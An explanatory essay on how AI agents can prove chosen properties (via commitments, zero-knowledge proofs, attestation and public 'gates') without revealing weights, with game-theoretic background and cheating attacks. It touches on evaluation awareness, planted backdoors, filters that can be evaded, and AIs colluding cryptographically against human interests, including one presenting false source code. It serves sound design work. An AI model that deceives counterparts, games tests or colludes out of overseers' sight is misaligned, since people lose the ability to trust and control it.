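# Proving chosen properties of an AI agent while keeping its code and weights private

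## Conditional cooperation, and why an agent would hide most of itself

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that acts for a person or firm by negotiating, buying, or trading data with other such programs. Two agents that meet can often both gain by cooperating, but each has reason to fear that the other will take the benefit and give nothing back. Because an agent is a program, it can in principle show a counterpart how it will behave, and theorists have studied games between programs that read each other's code since the 1980s. The simplest way to show this is to hand over the whole program, but a rival with a complete copy can search it for weaknesses or run it. Proving chosen properties of an agent while keeping its code and weights private is an attempt to make cooperation possible without these risks. Game theory describes what the agent has to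 prove, and cryptography and secure hardware provide ways to prove it.

### Why two opaque agents both withhold

Agents A and B each hold a dataset that the other could use. Each decides whether to share it, without seeing what the other decides. The payoffs, with A's first in each cell, are these:

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A withholds** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

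Put another way, receiving the other's data is worth 3 and giving away one's own costs 1.

If B shares, A gets 2 by sharing and 3 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets −1 by sharing and 0 by withholding. A therefore gets 1 more by withholding, whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both withhold and get 0, when they could each have had 2 by sharing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines by the order of a player's payoffs, from best to worst: lone defection, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, lone cooperation (here 3 > 2 > 0 > −1). Each player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that withholding is better. Mutual withholding is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

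Several obvious remedies fail. Talking does not help, because the players already know everything about the game and each prefers to defect whatever the other promises (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, 2020). Taking turns does not help either. If A shares first, B still gets 3 by keeping its data and only 2 by sharing, so A, foreseeing this, keeps its own data. David Hume described the same problem with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Committing to share unconditionally also fails, since B can then keep its data and get 3. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) states the general result that no one-sided, unconditional commitment leads to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

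Suppose A can bind itself to share if, and only if, B shares. B then gets 2 if it shares and 0 if it withholds, so it shares. *Conditional cooperation* here means cooperating if, and only if, the counterpart is shown to cooperate in return. The link between the two choices need not be perfect. Sharing lowers A's payoff by 1 and receiving B's data raises it by 3, so A gains on average if sharing raises the probability that B shares by more than one third. Between opaque agents, sharing does not raise that probability.

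Conditional policies may not determine an outcome when both sides adopt them. If A's policy is "do what B does" and B's is "do what A does", both could share or both could withhold. If B's policy is instead "do the opposite of A", no outcome satisfies both policies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the question of why anyone should trust an announced intention that its owner would profit from ignoring. Both problems look easier to solve when the players are programs, because a program that always halts returns one definite move and someone else can read it before it runs.

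### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) turns this idea into a game. Each player submits a program that can read the text of the other player's program, and the programs then pick the moves. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player would gain by submitting a different program. Such games are now commonly called "open-source games". *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), which tests language models as players, uses the same definition of program equilibrium.

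Tennenholtz's illustration is close to the dataset example, in which two programmers each decide whether to open some private resource, such as disk space, to public use. He proposes a program that compares its own text with the other program's, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit this program, both share and each gets 2. If B submits anything else, even a program that differs by one character, A's program withholds its resource and B gets at most 0. Neither programmer can do better by deviating, so the pair is a program equilibrium, and cooperation is a stable outcome of a game played once.

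Cooperation is possible in such a game but not guaranteed. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) notes that two programs that always withhold are still in equilibrium. Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold it down to, which is 0 in the dataset game. These outcomes include lopsided deals, such as one where A always shares and B shares half the time, which gives A an expected payoff of 0.5 and B 2.5.

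The copy check is weak because it compares text rather than behaviour. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues credit the same program to earlier work by Howard and McAfee, and observe that two versions of it written under different encodings would defect on each other. In a population of such programs, each small clique would defect on all the others. Their replacement, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

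FairBot has unlimited time to look for a proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied a version with a limit, called "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It receives the opponent's code and checks every possible proof of up to *k* characters. If one of them proves that the opponent will cooperate when given this program's code, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If the proof system is sound (proves only true statements), nobody can exploit the program, because it shares only when the opponent will share too. An opponent in the dataset game can therefore never get 3 against it.

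When two copies of this program meet, both cooperate if *k* is large enough. This is hard to see because A's program cooperates only if it proves that B's program cooperates, which depends on whether B's program proves that A's cooperates, and so on. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95% guessed that the proof search would run out and both programs would defect.

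The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic about formal systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if statement X has a proof, then X is true", then it can prove X. Let X be "both programs share", and suppose X had a short proof. Each program would find the proof, which shows that the other shares, and would therefore share too. So X would be true. This reasoning uses only the two programs' visible code, so the system can carry it out and prove "if X has a proof, then X is true". By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove X. The programs find that proof and share. Because they search only up to a fixed proof length, Critch and colleagues need a version of the theorem for proofs of bounded length, which is where the condition on *k* comes from.

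A pair of these programs is also a program equilibrium, because each player gets 2 and neither can get more by switching programs. Unlike the copy check, the method works even when the programs differ. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBot cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages, and even with some that use a different formal system. But it does not cooperate with an opponent whose code is too tangled for the search, even if that opponent would have cooperated. A neural network with billions of weights is probably too tangled.

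The program needs to prove only one statement about its opponent, and it uses the opponent's code only to find that proof. Critch and colleagues remark that if the search happened to begin with the right proof, both programs would finish in a tiny fraction of a second. The opponent could therefore supply a proof for the program to check. Cooperation still requires some disclosure. Duclaux and colleagues show that when programs learn nothing about each other, choosing a program amounts to choosing a move in the original game, where both players defect. But inspection can be partial, and there are good reasons to prefer that.

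### What full disclosure gives away

If A publishes everything anyway, B can look up how A responds to threats. An agent that refuses to give in will receive fewer threats, so a reputation for refusing is valuable. But refusing regardless of the stakes would be foolish, so a sensible design gives in above some level of harm. A wants others to believe that this level is very high or doesn't exist. If A's code shows that it surrenders its dataset once the threatened loss passes 50, an extorter knows that threatening a loss of 40 will fail and threatening 51 will work. A's limit on computing time is also sensitive, because an opponent who knows how many steps A will deliberate for can construct a deal just complicated enough to use up those steps.

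A also has reason to hide its weights, the numbers that training has set in its neural network. Whoever has a copy can run the model without paying for the training, and A's owner cannot take the copy back. The economist Kenneth Arrow identified this problem for information goods in general in 1972. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but a buyer who has inspected it already has it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) extends the point to any coordination that requires parties to share private information, because they cannot credibly promise not to exploit what they have seen. An agent that discloses its weights to earn trust is in the same position as Arrow's seller, since the other party then has the weights.

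Having the weights also makes it easier to attack the model. An attacker who has them can calculate how each small change to a message shifts the model's output, keep the changes that help, and repeat this offline as often as needed. Someone who can only send messages to the running agent has to work largely by trial and error, and A's owner can notice the attempts and block them.

An agent may also hold private facts about the person or firm behind it. An agent that trades will often carry a reservation price, the lowest price its owner would accept, and a buyer who reads it has no reason to offer more. Even rules that look harmless can reveal such facts. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, consider a seller who posts the price that maximises her profit. A buyer who knows what she believes about demand can work backwards from the price to her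 cost, which may be a trade secret. If she thinks the buyer's valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, her best price is halfway between her cost and 100, so a price of 80 reveals a cost of 60.

Canetti and colleagues also retell a case in which a trusted go-between failed. The poet Goethe wanted to know how much his publisher would pay for the right to print one of his poems. He set a secret minimum price, left it with his lawyer, and invited an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that much. Goethe needed the price to be both secret and fixed, because if he had kept it entirely to himself, he could have raised it after seeing the bid.

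### Fixing a secret and proving one fact about it

Cryptography can do this without a lawyer. A *hash* is a short string that a public function computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. A *cryptographic commitment* is a short string that reveals nothing about a hidden value but prevents its author from changing that value later. One simple way to make a commitment is to join the value to a long random number and publish the hash of the result. If Goethe had published the hash of his price alone, the publisher could have hashed every plausible price until one matched. The random number makes this search infeasible, and Goethe could still have opened the commitment after the bid by disclosing the price and the random number, which anyone could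 then hash to check.

Canetti and colleagues use a testable definition of "reveals nothing." An observer sees the messages that go with two different hidden values, in random order, and has to guess which belongs to which. The scheme hides its contents if no observer with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance. The guarantee rests on the assumption that certain well-studied problems, such as factoring large numbers, are hard, the same kind of assumption that web encryption relies on. On this basis they construct a protocol in which a seller commits to a hidden selling rule, proves that it has the properties buyers care about, and then runs it without ever disclosing it. They conclude that commitment does not require disclosure. Their theorem covers selling rules, which are far smaller than a language model, so it shows that proving properties of a hidden rule is possible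 in principle, but not how practical this would be for a whole agent.

When A and B are agents, a commitment to A's code fixes that code but doesn't show B what it does. Three tools can give B that information. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Secure multiparty computation* (MPC) lets several parties compute a joint result from private inputs and learn only the result. *Remote attestation* gives a distant party a hardware-signed report of which program is running in an enclave, a part of a processor or virtual machine whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Dafoe and colleagues use the term "structured transparency" for arrangements like these, in which the owner of some information allows its use for one narrow purpose and otherwise keeps it private.

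### The gate

Even with these tools, it is hard to prove "A will share" about a language model, because its output depends on all of its weights and on whatever text reaches it. It is easier to move the decision to a *gate*, a small program with public code that controls an agent's move and enforces a rule, whatever the private model behind it would have done. Let A's gate be a program G that alone holds the key to A's dataset. G releases the data if B is shown to share in return, and otherwise withholds them. The model's weights, instructions, reservation price and the point at which it would give in to a threat all stay private. The model can bargain in any way, but it cannot make G break the rule.

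B can now read a short public text instead of a model. Both standard programs also become more practical at this scale. Tennenholtz's comparison of texts is brittle when applied to whole agents, but A and B can easily adopt the same published gate even if their models differ in every respect. Proof search is also more likely to succeed, because developers can write a gate that is easy to analyse.

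Whether B can safely share then depends on the *claim*, the exact statement about an agent that its owner sets out to prove. In the example, A's claim is "program G issues my move". Without proof of this claim, A could show B program G while A's model handled the dataset by some other route. If B shared after reading G, B would get −1 and A would get 3.

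## Choosing a claim that supports cooperation

A can prove many true things about itself that give B no reason to share. A claim is useful only if A could not show B the same valid proof and still withhold its dataset. If A could, B has learned nothing about whether A will share and should treat A as if it had proved nothing.

An *undetectable deviation* is a change in an agent's behavior that doesn't affect anything its counterpart can observe. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when both players can deviate this way, they are back in the original game, where both withhold.

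### Why undetectable deviations undo cooperation

In their model, each program receives a signal that a fixed rule computes from the other player's submitted program. If every program produces a different signal, the players are in the open-source game, where each can identify the other's program exactly. If all programs produce the same signal, the players learn nothing. A proved claim falls between these extremes. B's program receives "proved" or "not proved" and cannot distinguish two programs that both satisfy the claim.

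A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program they might submit, every signal it might receive and every possible move, some substitute program makes that move on receiving that signal and produces the same signal for the opponent as the original program. The theorem states that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In a pure program equilibrium, each player submits one definite program instead of drawing one at random.

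To see how the proof works in the dataset game, suppose A and B submit programs that share with each other. A could replace its program with one that withholds but produces the same signal. B's program would receive the same input as before and still share, so A would get 3 instead of 2. The original pair is therefore not an equilibrium. The same argument rules out any outcome where only one player shares, because that player could move from −1 to 0 by withholding. Mutual withholding is still an equilibrium when both programs always withhold, because they ignore their input and neither player can change the other's move by submitting a different program.

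Duclaux and colleagues also prove that if only one player can deviate undetectably, that player's move in any pure equilibrium must still be the best reply to the other's move. In the dataset game, the best reply is always to withhold. So if A can deviate undetectably and B cannot, A withholds. B would then get −1 by sharing but can secure at least 0 by submitting a program that always withholds, so B withholds too. Undetectable deviations by one agent are therefore enough to prevent the exchange, so both agents need a claim that passes the test.

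Passing the test makes cooperation possible but not certain, and it requires little disclosure. B only has to recognise that A's program belongs to a group whose members all share with B if B shares, so A can keep private anything that differs between members. If A switches to another program in the group, it still shares, but if it switches to one outside the group, B detects the change and withholds.

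Black-box testing, in which B sends inputs to A's agent and sees only the replies, usually fails the test. Suppose B sends 1,000 practice offers and A's agent shares every time. A could be running a program that shares in those 1,000 cases and withholds in all others. Duclaux and colleagues point out in a footnote that testing can deter such behaviour only if the agent cannot tell real inputs from test inputs. For example, if all the practice offers concern dummy datasets, a program that shares dummy datasets and withholds real ones will pass. They connect this to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to recognise when they are being tested.

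### Seven kinds of claim

The table lists seven kinds of claim A could make, what each lets A keep private, and how A could still withhold if the claim were true.

| Kind of claim | Example for A | What can stay private | How A could still withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output of a hidden model | "My model answered 'share' to this offer" | Weights, and the offer itself | Ignore the answer, or act on a different one |
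| A rule that holds for all inputs | "My model answers 'share' to every offer in this range" | Weights | Wait for an offer outside the range, or ignore the answer |
| Identity with a known program | "I run program P" | Private data that P reads | Feed P data that make it withhold |
| A public gate around a private model | "Program G issues my move" | Weights, instructions, prices | Exploit a flaw in G, or bypass it |
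| How a model was trained | "This training run produced my model" | Training data and weights | Rely on behaviour that the training left in place |
| Past conduct | "I shared in 40 earlier exchanges" | Partners and terms | Change programs, or omit the bad exchanges |
| A test score | "My model shared in 99% of test cases" | Weights, and possibly the test cases | Behave differently outside the test |

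Claims about how a model was trained give little assurance about how it will behave, even though its dispositions come from training. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how cryptography and AI can support each other. A record of the training data doesn't prove that those data produced the model. Even knowing the data exactly doesn't settle how the model will behave, because the training procedure and the computing environment also affect its behaviour. Random variation between runs makes it infeasible to check the weights by repeating the training. Someone who has the weights still has no generally effective way to find a backdoor, a behaviour that somebody planted during training.

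An agent A can prove its past conduct to another agent B quite privately if the results of earlier exchanges are public under random tokens instead of names. A proves to B in zero knowledge that it owns certain tokens, without showing anyone else which exchanges were its own. However, A chooses which tokens to mention, and may have built a good record in small exchanges in order to cheat in a large one. A good record might still make B more confident, but it doesn't constrain A's next move.

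Allen and colleagues describe the usual procedure for proving a single output. The prover publishes the output along with commitments to the model and the input, then proves that the hidden model turns the hidden input into that output. B learns that a fixed model once answered "share", but not whether A will act on the answer or how many other inputs A tried before finding one that produced it. Allen and colleagues add that knowing which model someone ran does not make its answers trustworthy.

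A proof that a rule holds for "all" inputs usually covers only the inputs within some region. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives proofs of this kind for neural networks with hidden weights. The prover and verifier agree on one input *x₀* and a distance ε. The prover then shows that the network puts every input whose coordinates each differ from those of *x₀* by at most ε in the same category as *x₀*. If an offer consists of a few numbers, such as a price and a record count, A could prove that its model accepts every offer within 1% of a reference offer, but the model could still refuse one that is 2% away. Most messages that a language model receives in a negotiation will not be close to any reference message.

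Tennenholtz's copy check relies on an identity claim. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a way to prove, without disclosing the code, that an agent runs a committed program under a certified configuration. B must then trust whoever certified the program about what it does. B also learns little from an identity proof if the program's behaviour depends mostly on private data. For example, if program P loads and follows whatever weights and instructions A supplies, A can prove that it runs P and still do anything.

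The claim "program G issues my move" is also an identity claim, but developers write G so that the private model cannot alter the rule. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built this type of gate for safety filters. A public wrapper program runs the developer's private agent and passes its inputs and outputs through a public filter, and the hardware signs a report identifying the wrapper. They warn against interpreting or advertising the result as a proof of safety. In their tests on a dataset of chat messages, one filter, itself a language model, caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of its alarms were false. Because the filter is public, a malicious developer can also look for harmful responses that get past it, and the claim "this filter checked my response" would still be true of those responses.

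A's gate can avoid that problem because its rule is exact, so a short program can check whether B's proof is valid without making a judgement. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, makes a similar distinction for a system where one agent proves facts about private data to another. The system can prove that a client's order is at most $10 million, but not that a message is appropriate for the client, because that judgement does not reduce to arithmetic.

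Even an exact claim can leave gaps. Jin and colleagues note that a private agent that can run commands inside the protected environment might bypass the filter, and they suggest loading the private part only as non-executable text. Gopalakrishna adds that a proof does not constrain anyone who can reach the protected action without the proof. For example, if A has a second key to its dataset, A may be able to alter or delete the file before G releases it.

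Gopalakrishna also stresses that a proof concerns the value the prover committed to, which may differ from the value in the original records. In the dataset game, A could put a worthless file behind G. G would release it as promised, but B would get nothing useful. So A's claim should also identify the file, for instance by its hash, and B needs a reason to believe that this hash belongs to the real dataset, such as a signature from the organisation that collected the data. With these additions, the gate claim passes the test.

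### How sure B has to be

B will never be completely certain that A's claim is true. Let *q* be the probability that B assigns to the claim after checking the proof. Assume that A shares if and only if B shares when the claim is true, and that A withholds when it is false. Let R be the payoff from mutual sharing, P from mutual withholding and S from sharing alone.

If B withholds, it gets P either way. If B shares, it gets R with probability *q* and S with probability 1 − *q*. Sharing is therefore at least as good when

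*q*R + (1 − *q*)S ≥ P, which rearranges to *q* ≥ (P − S) / (R − S).

With the payoffs of the dataset game, this is (0 + 1) / (2 + 1) = 1/3, so B should share if it is at least one-third sure that A's claim holds. The payoff of 3 for withholding while A shares doesn't appear in the formula because B can't get it. A withholds whenever B does if the claim is true, and always withholds if it is false.

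The threshold is low because B risks little. If B instead lost 10 by giving away its data and gained 12 from A's data, mutual sharing would still net B 2, but sharing when A does not would lose B 10. The threshold would then rise to 10/12, or about 83%.

The mathematics of the proof may be the most reliable part of B's evidence. Suppose B is 99% sure that the hardware report is genuine, 80% sure that G holds the only key, and 90% sure that G's code has no flaw. If these doubts are independent, *q* is about 0.71, which is more than enough for the original exchange but not enough for the larger one. B would then do better to investigate who holds the key, the assumption it is least sure of, than to ask for a stronger proof system.

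B's confidence also depends on how many dishonest agents could pass the same check. Suppose B believes that 20% of the agents it meets run behind a working gate, and that all of these pass the check, along with a fraction *f* of the others. After A passes, B's confidence is *q* = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*f*). If none of the others can pass, *q* is 1. If half can, *q* is 1/3 and B is indifferent. If all can, *q* is 0.2, the same as before the check.

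Undetectable deviations push *f* towards 1. Once owners know what B checks, those who intend to withhold will submit programs that pass, if such programs exist. A weak check, such as a test score, might therefore work while few people have adapted to it and fail later. A check that a withholding program cannot pass avoids this problem.

Duclaux and colleagues build a similar threshold, called *caution*, into some of their programs. Such a program shares if it assigns at least that much probability to opponents it would share with. Unlike FairBot or the other proof-searching programs, it can lose, because its actual opponent may not be one it would share with. In their simulations, more cautious programs needed more information about each other to sustain full cooperation. In the dataset game, a program with caution below 1/3 would accept exchanges that cost it money on average.

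### What a series of true claims gives away

B has good reason to ask for several claims, since each may close another gap. But even if each proof reveals only that one statement is true, B can combine the statements to learn more. Suppose A is also selling a second dataset, and A's reservation price for it is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,048,575, which gives 2²⁰ possible values. A buyer asks A to prove whether the price is at least $524,288, the midpoint. Either answer rules out half of the values, and the buyer then asks about the midpoint of the rest.

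If A's price is 700,000, the answers to the first four questions are yes, no, yes and no, and the buyer knows the price is between 655,360 and 720,895. After ten questions the buyer has narrowed the price to 1,024 possible values, and after 20 it knows the exact price. This method is called binary search. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) notes that it finds one value among N in about log₂ N comparisons.

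A buyer can't do much better with yes-or-no questions. *On the generic structures of the protocols for quantum auction* (2026) gives a general limit of *n* × log₂ *m* bits on what *n* answers can reveal when each has *m* possible values. Twenty yes-or-no answers therefore reveal at most 20 bits, just enough to identify one value in 2²⁰. Answers with more possible values can reveal more. In an auction, repeatedly asking whether any bid reaches a certain level can find the highest bid without revealing anything else. Asking how many bids reach each level also reveals information about the losing bids.

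Refusing to answer may not help A. In Gopalakrishna's system, an honest prover produces no proof if the statement is false, such as a claim that a $12.5 million order is within the $10 million limit. A buyer who knows that A would have supplied a proof if it could will infer from A's silence that the statement is false.

The damage from disclosing a reservation value depends on the buyer. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that bargain on behalf of users, the scripted counterparty offers the agent's reservation value once the agent discloses it, and holds there. If A would accept 700,000 and such a buyer would have paid 900,000, the buyer keeps the 200,000 difference. The counterparty is deliberately harsher than today's language models, which often fail to exploit a reservation value they know. A more capable buyer might exploit it.

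A can limit the leak by fixing its list of claims in advance, because binary search depends on choosing each question based on the previous answer. If A will only prove whether its price is at least 250,000, 500,000 or 750,000, a buyer can ask all three questions and learn which of four bands contains the price, but cannot narrow it further. In Gopalakrishna's design, a governance team writes and signs the list of permitted claims, and the agents cannot add to it. This also stops a manipulated agent from registering a limit so loose that every order satisfies it, and then truthfully proving compliance.

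A fixed list does not protect a secret that changes. *Private Vulnerability Testing for User Oversharing* (2026) describes a service that reveals only whether a count reaches a threshold. If someone asks the same question before and after the data change, a different answer shows that the change moved the count across the threshold. If A proves on Monday that its price is at least 500,000 and cannot prove it on Friday, the buyer learns that A's owner has become more willing to sell. The paper mentions random noise, rate limits and restrictions on repeated queries as possible remedies but does not develop them.

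Limits on the number of questions need to cover more than one conversation. *P²RAG* (2026), a system for searching private documents, lets a user find the most relevant ones by repeatedly halving a range of distances. Each step reveals a count, so the servers cap the number of steps per query. But a user can resume the search in the next query, so the cap slows the leak without limiting the total. A should therefore keep one running total for each secret across all buyers, because one buyer may return under a new name or compare answers with others.

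Noise is less suitable when a counterpart needs the claim to trust A. If A sometimes gives a wrong answer on purpose, B must lower *q*. A buyer willing to ask more questions can also use a version of binary search that tolerates errors.

The gate claim largely avoids this kind of leak. "Program G issues my move" is true whatever price A has in mind and whichever model it runs, so B can check it repeatedly without learning anything about either. B and others may still learn when and how often A produces proofs. Gopalakrishna notes that a burst of checks against a trading limit reveals trading activity even if the amounts stay hidden. Similarly, a run of fresh proofs from G could show that A is about to exchange data.

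## Tying the claim to the agent that will act

A proof about program G does not by itself show that G will make A's move. A could prove how G behaves and then act through another program, and the proof would still be valid.

Nisan Stiennon raised this objection in comments on *Proof of Collusion*, an online essay about how cryptography might let AI systems cooperate against human interests. In his example, an AI writes the program "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation" and presents it to another AI as its own source code. The other AI cooperates, and the first defects. The proofs show that an agent has a cooperative program, but B also needs to know that this program is the one that will act.

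A publisher's signature on a program does not prove that this program is the one that will run. *VET Your Agent* (2025), which proposes ways to authenticate what an agent executes, observes that such signatures link a file to its publisher before the file runs. Whoever controls the machine can still run another program, tamper with the inputs or forge the outputs.

Stiennon thought that an agent could prove it is the program it displays by combining enclaves, secure boot (a computer's check of each piece of software before starting it), audits of chip factories, and mathematical proofs about chip designs. With the gate, B has less to verify, because B only needs to know that nothing except program G can make A's move, not that A's whole agent is G. A can attach a proof to the move, give G control of whatever makes the move count, or deal with a party that rejects moves without a proof. Most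 exchanges need a combination of these methods.

### Attaching a proof to the move

The procedure for proving a single output also works for a move. A commits to program P in advance and sends each move with a proof that P, given B's message and A's private inputs, returned exactly this move. *Binding Agent ID* writes the statement as

P(x_pub, x_prv) = y and Commit(P) = C,

where C is the published commitment, x_pub the public input, x_prv the private input and y the move. Any edit to P produces a different commitment, so A cannot construct a valid proof for an edited program. The move also has to be specific. A proof that P returned "share" could accompany any file, whereas "give B the key to the file with hash *h*, in session *s*" fits only one act.

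*ZK-SenseLM* (2025) applies the idea to a neural network that interprets wireless signals and declines to act when its confidence is too low. Its proof is meant to show that the weights match a registered hash, that nobody has changed the confidence threshold, and that the action follows from the network's output. The verifier sees neither the weights nor the raw signal.

Sokolov's *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) uses a security chip instead of a zero-knowledge proof. The chip signs a report on the software that the machine loaded, and Sokolov added to the report a hash of the agent's recorded outcome and a random number from the checker. In four test cases, the checker accepted the honest record, flagged a changed model measurement, detected a reused report, and rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine report. The chip was emulated in software and a stand-in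 value represented the model, so the tests show that the protocol works, but not that a real machine would withstand tampering by its owner.

A proof attached to the move cannot catch cheating in the dataset game, because A cheats by withholding the data, which leaves B with no proof to check. If A does send the data, B no longer cares which program sent them. G therefore needs the power to carry out its own decision.

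### Giving the gate custody

In several recent designs, a small trusted component holds an agent's keys and the language model never sees them. *AgentKernel* (2026), an operating system for agents, keeps the private key in the system's core and gives agent code only a handle to request signatures. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) treats the agent as untrusted and puts the keys in a separate process, which enforces the owner's mandates when it signs. Each key works at only one service, and the software around the model reads the destination from the live connection, so a manipulated model cannot obtain a signature for one service and use it at another. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes Turnkey, a signing service that aims to make the policy check inseparable from the signature by having an isolated signer sign only requests that satisfy the rules.

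A could give G custody of the dataset by loading the file into G, which runs in an enclave. G checks the file's hash, encrypts the file with a new random key and sends the encrypted version to B, who cannot read it yet. Once G receives evidence that B has shared, it sends B the key. A still has the original file, but this does B no harm because A can no longer alter or withdraw B's copy.

When G controls an account, A's claim must also state that G generated the signing key itself and never released it. Otherwise, A's owner could keep a copy of the key and empty the account before G pays.

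Custody does not stop A from switching G off. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), which gives an agent on a blockchain its own cryptographic identity, acknowledges that a single operator can still halt the agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that commitments built into an agent's weights have the same limit, because the user can shut the agent down. A could collect B's data and turn off the machine before G releases the key.

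Escrow removes that option by placing the assets with somebody A cannot switch off. A and B each make a deposit, and the escrow holder either releases both deposits or returns both. A *smart contract*, a program that the many computers of a blockchain run jointly, can replace the human holder, and Chan and colleagues note that B can verify the contract for itself. But Allen and colleagues point out that blockchains do not keep their contents confidential by default, so a contract cannot simply store the key to A's dataset. It can more easily hold money that A forfeits if the key does not reach B. The contract must still detect whether the key arrived, and Chan and colleagues warn that smart contracts are useless without a reliable digital connection to the facts they depend on.

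### Refusing moves that carry no proof

Many of an agent's actions take effect only when another party carries them out, as when a bank executes a payment, and that party can insist on a proof. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), a study of trust between language-model agents, counts the actions a model proposes separately from those that take effect. On a guarded connection, a protected action takes effect only if its proof verifies, so persuading the model to propose it is not enough. However, if an attacker has compromised the signers, a valid proof can support a false claim.

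*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) puts a hub between agents and consequential actions. When a decision depends on a calculation, such as a drug dose, the agent can run approved code and submit a proof that this code produced the result. The hub checks the proof against the registered hash of an audited version of the code and uses only results whose proofs pass. Each completed action yields a signed receipt, and the policy for a later action can require that receipt.

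B should require a proof before releasing its dataset, which A wants, because refusing A's data for lack of a proof gains B nothing. B's gate can release B's data only in response to a request that G issued, so that A's other programs get nothing. The proof has to cover the request itself, because A could attach a proof showing only that it runs G somewhere to a request that G never made. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) distinguishes evidence about a concrete request from evidence about an agent's identity or credentials. Its proofs refer to the requested action, the context, the policy that applies, and freshness parameters.

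### Old proofs and borrowed proofs

In a *replay attack*, a dishonest party stores a valid proof and presents it again later. A could run G on Monday, save the hardware report, and replace G on Tuesday. B prevents this by sending a *nonce*, a random number it has never used before, and accepting only a report that contains it. A cannot have prepared such a report in advance.

B also needs a session identifier that names the parties and the exchange, so that A cannot reuse a proof that G made for agent C. B needs an expiry date too, to limit how long it relies on the answer, because A could replace G a minute after passing the check. Sokolov notes that the internet's standard architecture for attestation also allows synchronised clocks or epoch identifiers in place of nonces.

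These measures do not stop a *relay attack*. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a protocol for attesting client programs, describes how a malicious program forwards the verifier's request to another machine that runs the expected software, then presents that machine's report as its own. The report is fresh because the other machine has just made it. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a version with physical devices, called the "cuckoo attack". *Proof of Cloud* (2025) treats relaying as the main threat to establishing where a protected virtual machine runs.

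B can defend itself by requiring the report to include an encryption key. G generates a key pair for the session, keeps the private key, and has the hardware sign the public key together with B's nonce. B then encrypts all its messages with the public key. If A forwards the challenge to an honest copy of G elsewhere, only that copy can read what B sends, and it applies G's rule. The report should also include the hash of A's file, so that B knows this copy of G holds the dataset.

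### Updates and copies

An update changes the code and therefore the commitment, so a proof about the old version does not carry over, and B has to decide which new versions to accept. If B accepts any version that A's owner has signed, B learns only that a program signed by A's owner issues A's move, and the owner can sign one that withholds. B can instead keep its own list of accepted hashes or use an independent reviewer's list. A could also return to an old version with a known flaw and truthfully prove that it is running that version, so entries on the list need expiry dates and the reviewer needs a way to revoke them. When G holds money, the old version must also hand its key only to a successor on the list.

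A can retrain its private model every day without a new review, because the claim covers only G.

Several copies of G can run at once, all with the same measurement. Two copies can safely promise the same dataset to two buyers, but not the same deposit. If A backs promises to B and C with one deposit of 5, each copy of G can prove that the deposit exists, but the deposit can fully compensate only B or C. B and C need a registry or escrow holder that records each pledge.

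Copies of G can also hurt A. If two copies guard different datasets, B could share one dataset, show both copies the same receipt, and receive two in return. A receipt that identifies the session prevents this.

A unique key does not guarantee a unique agent. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, the same key could register agents under other programs or on other blockchains, and the paper leaves open whether to prevent this. *SinClave* (2023) showed that an attacker could use an enclave the user trusts to get past attestation and obtain the user's secrets. It proposed limiting each enclave to a single instance.

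The table applies these measures to the dataset exchange.

| How A tries to cheat | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| Show B program G, then let another program decide | G has custody of the key to B's encrypted copy |
| Attach G's proof to a request that G never made | The proof contains a hash of the request |
| Present last week's proof, or one made for agent C | A nonce and a session identifier |
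| Forward B's challenge to an honest machine | The report contains the session's encryption key |
| Damage or swap the file before release | G checks the hash, and B receives the encrypted file in advance |
| Replace G with a version that withholds | B's list of accepted versions, with expiry dates |
| Back two promises with one deposit | A registry or escrow holder records each pledge |
| Tell G that B has withheld | G accepts only evidence that B has signed, though A can still block B's messages |
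| Switch G off after receiving B's data | Escrow, or a protocol that settles who moves first |
| Resell B's data | None of these measures |

### Acts outside the channel

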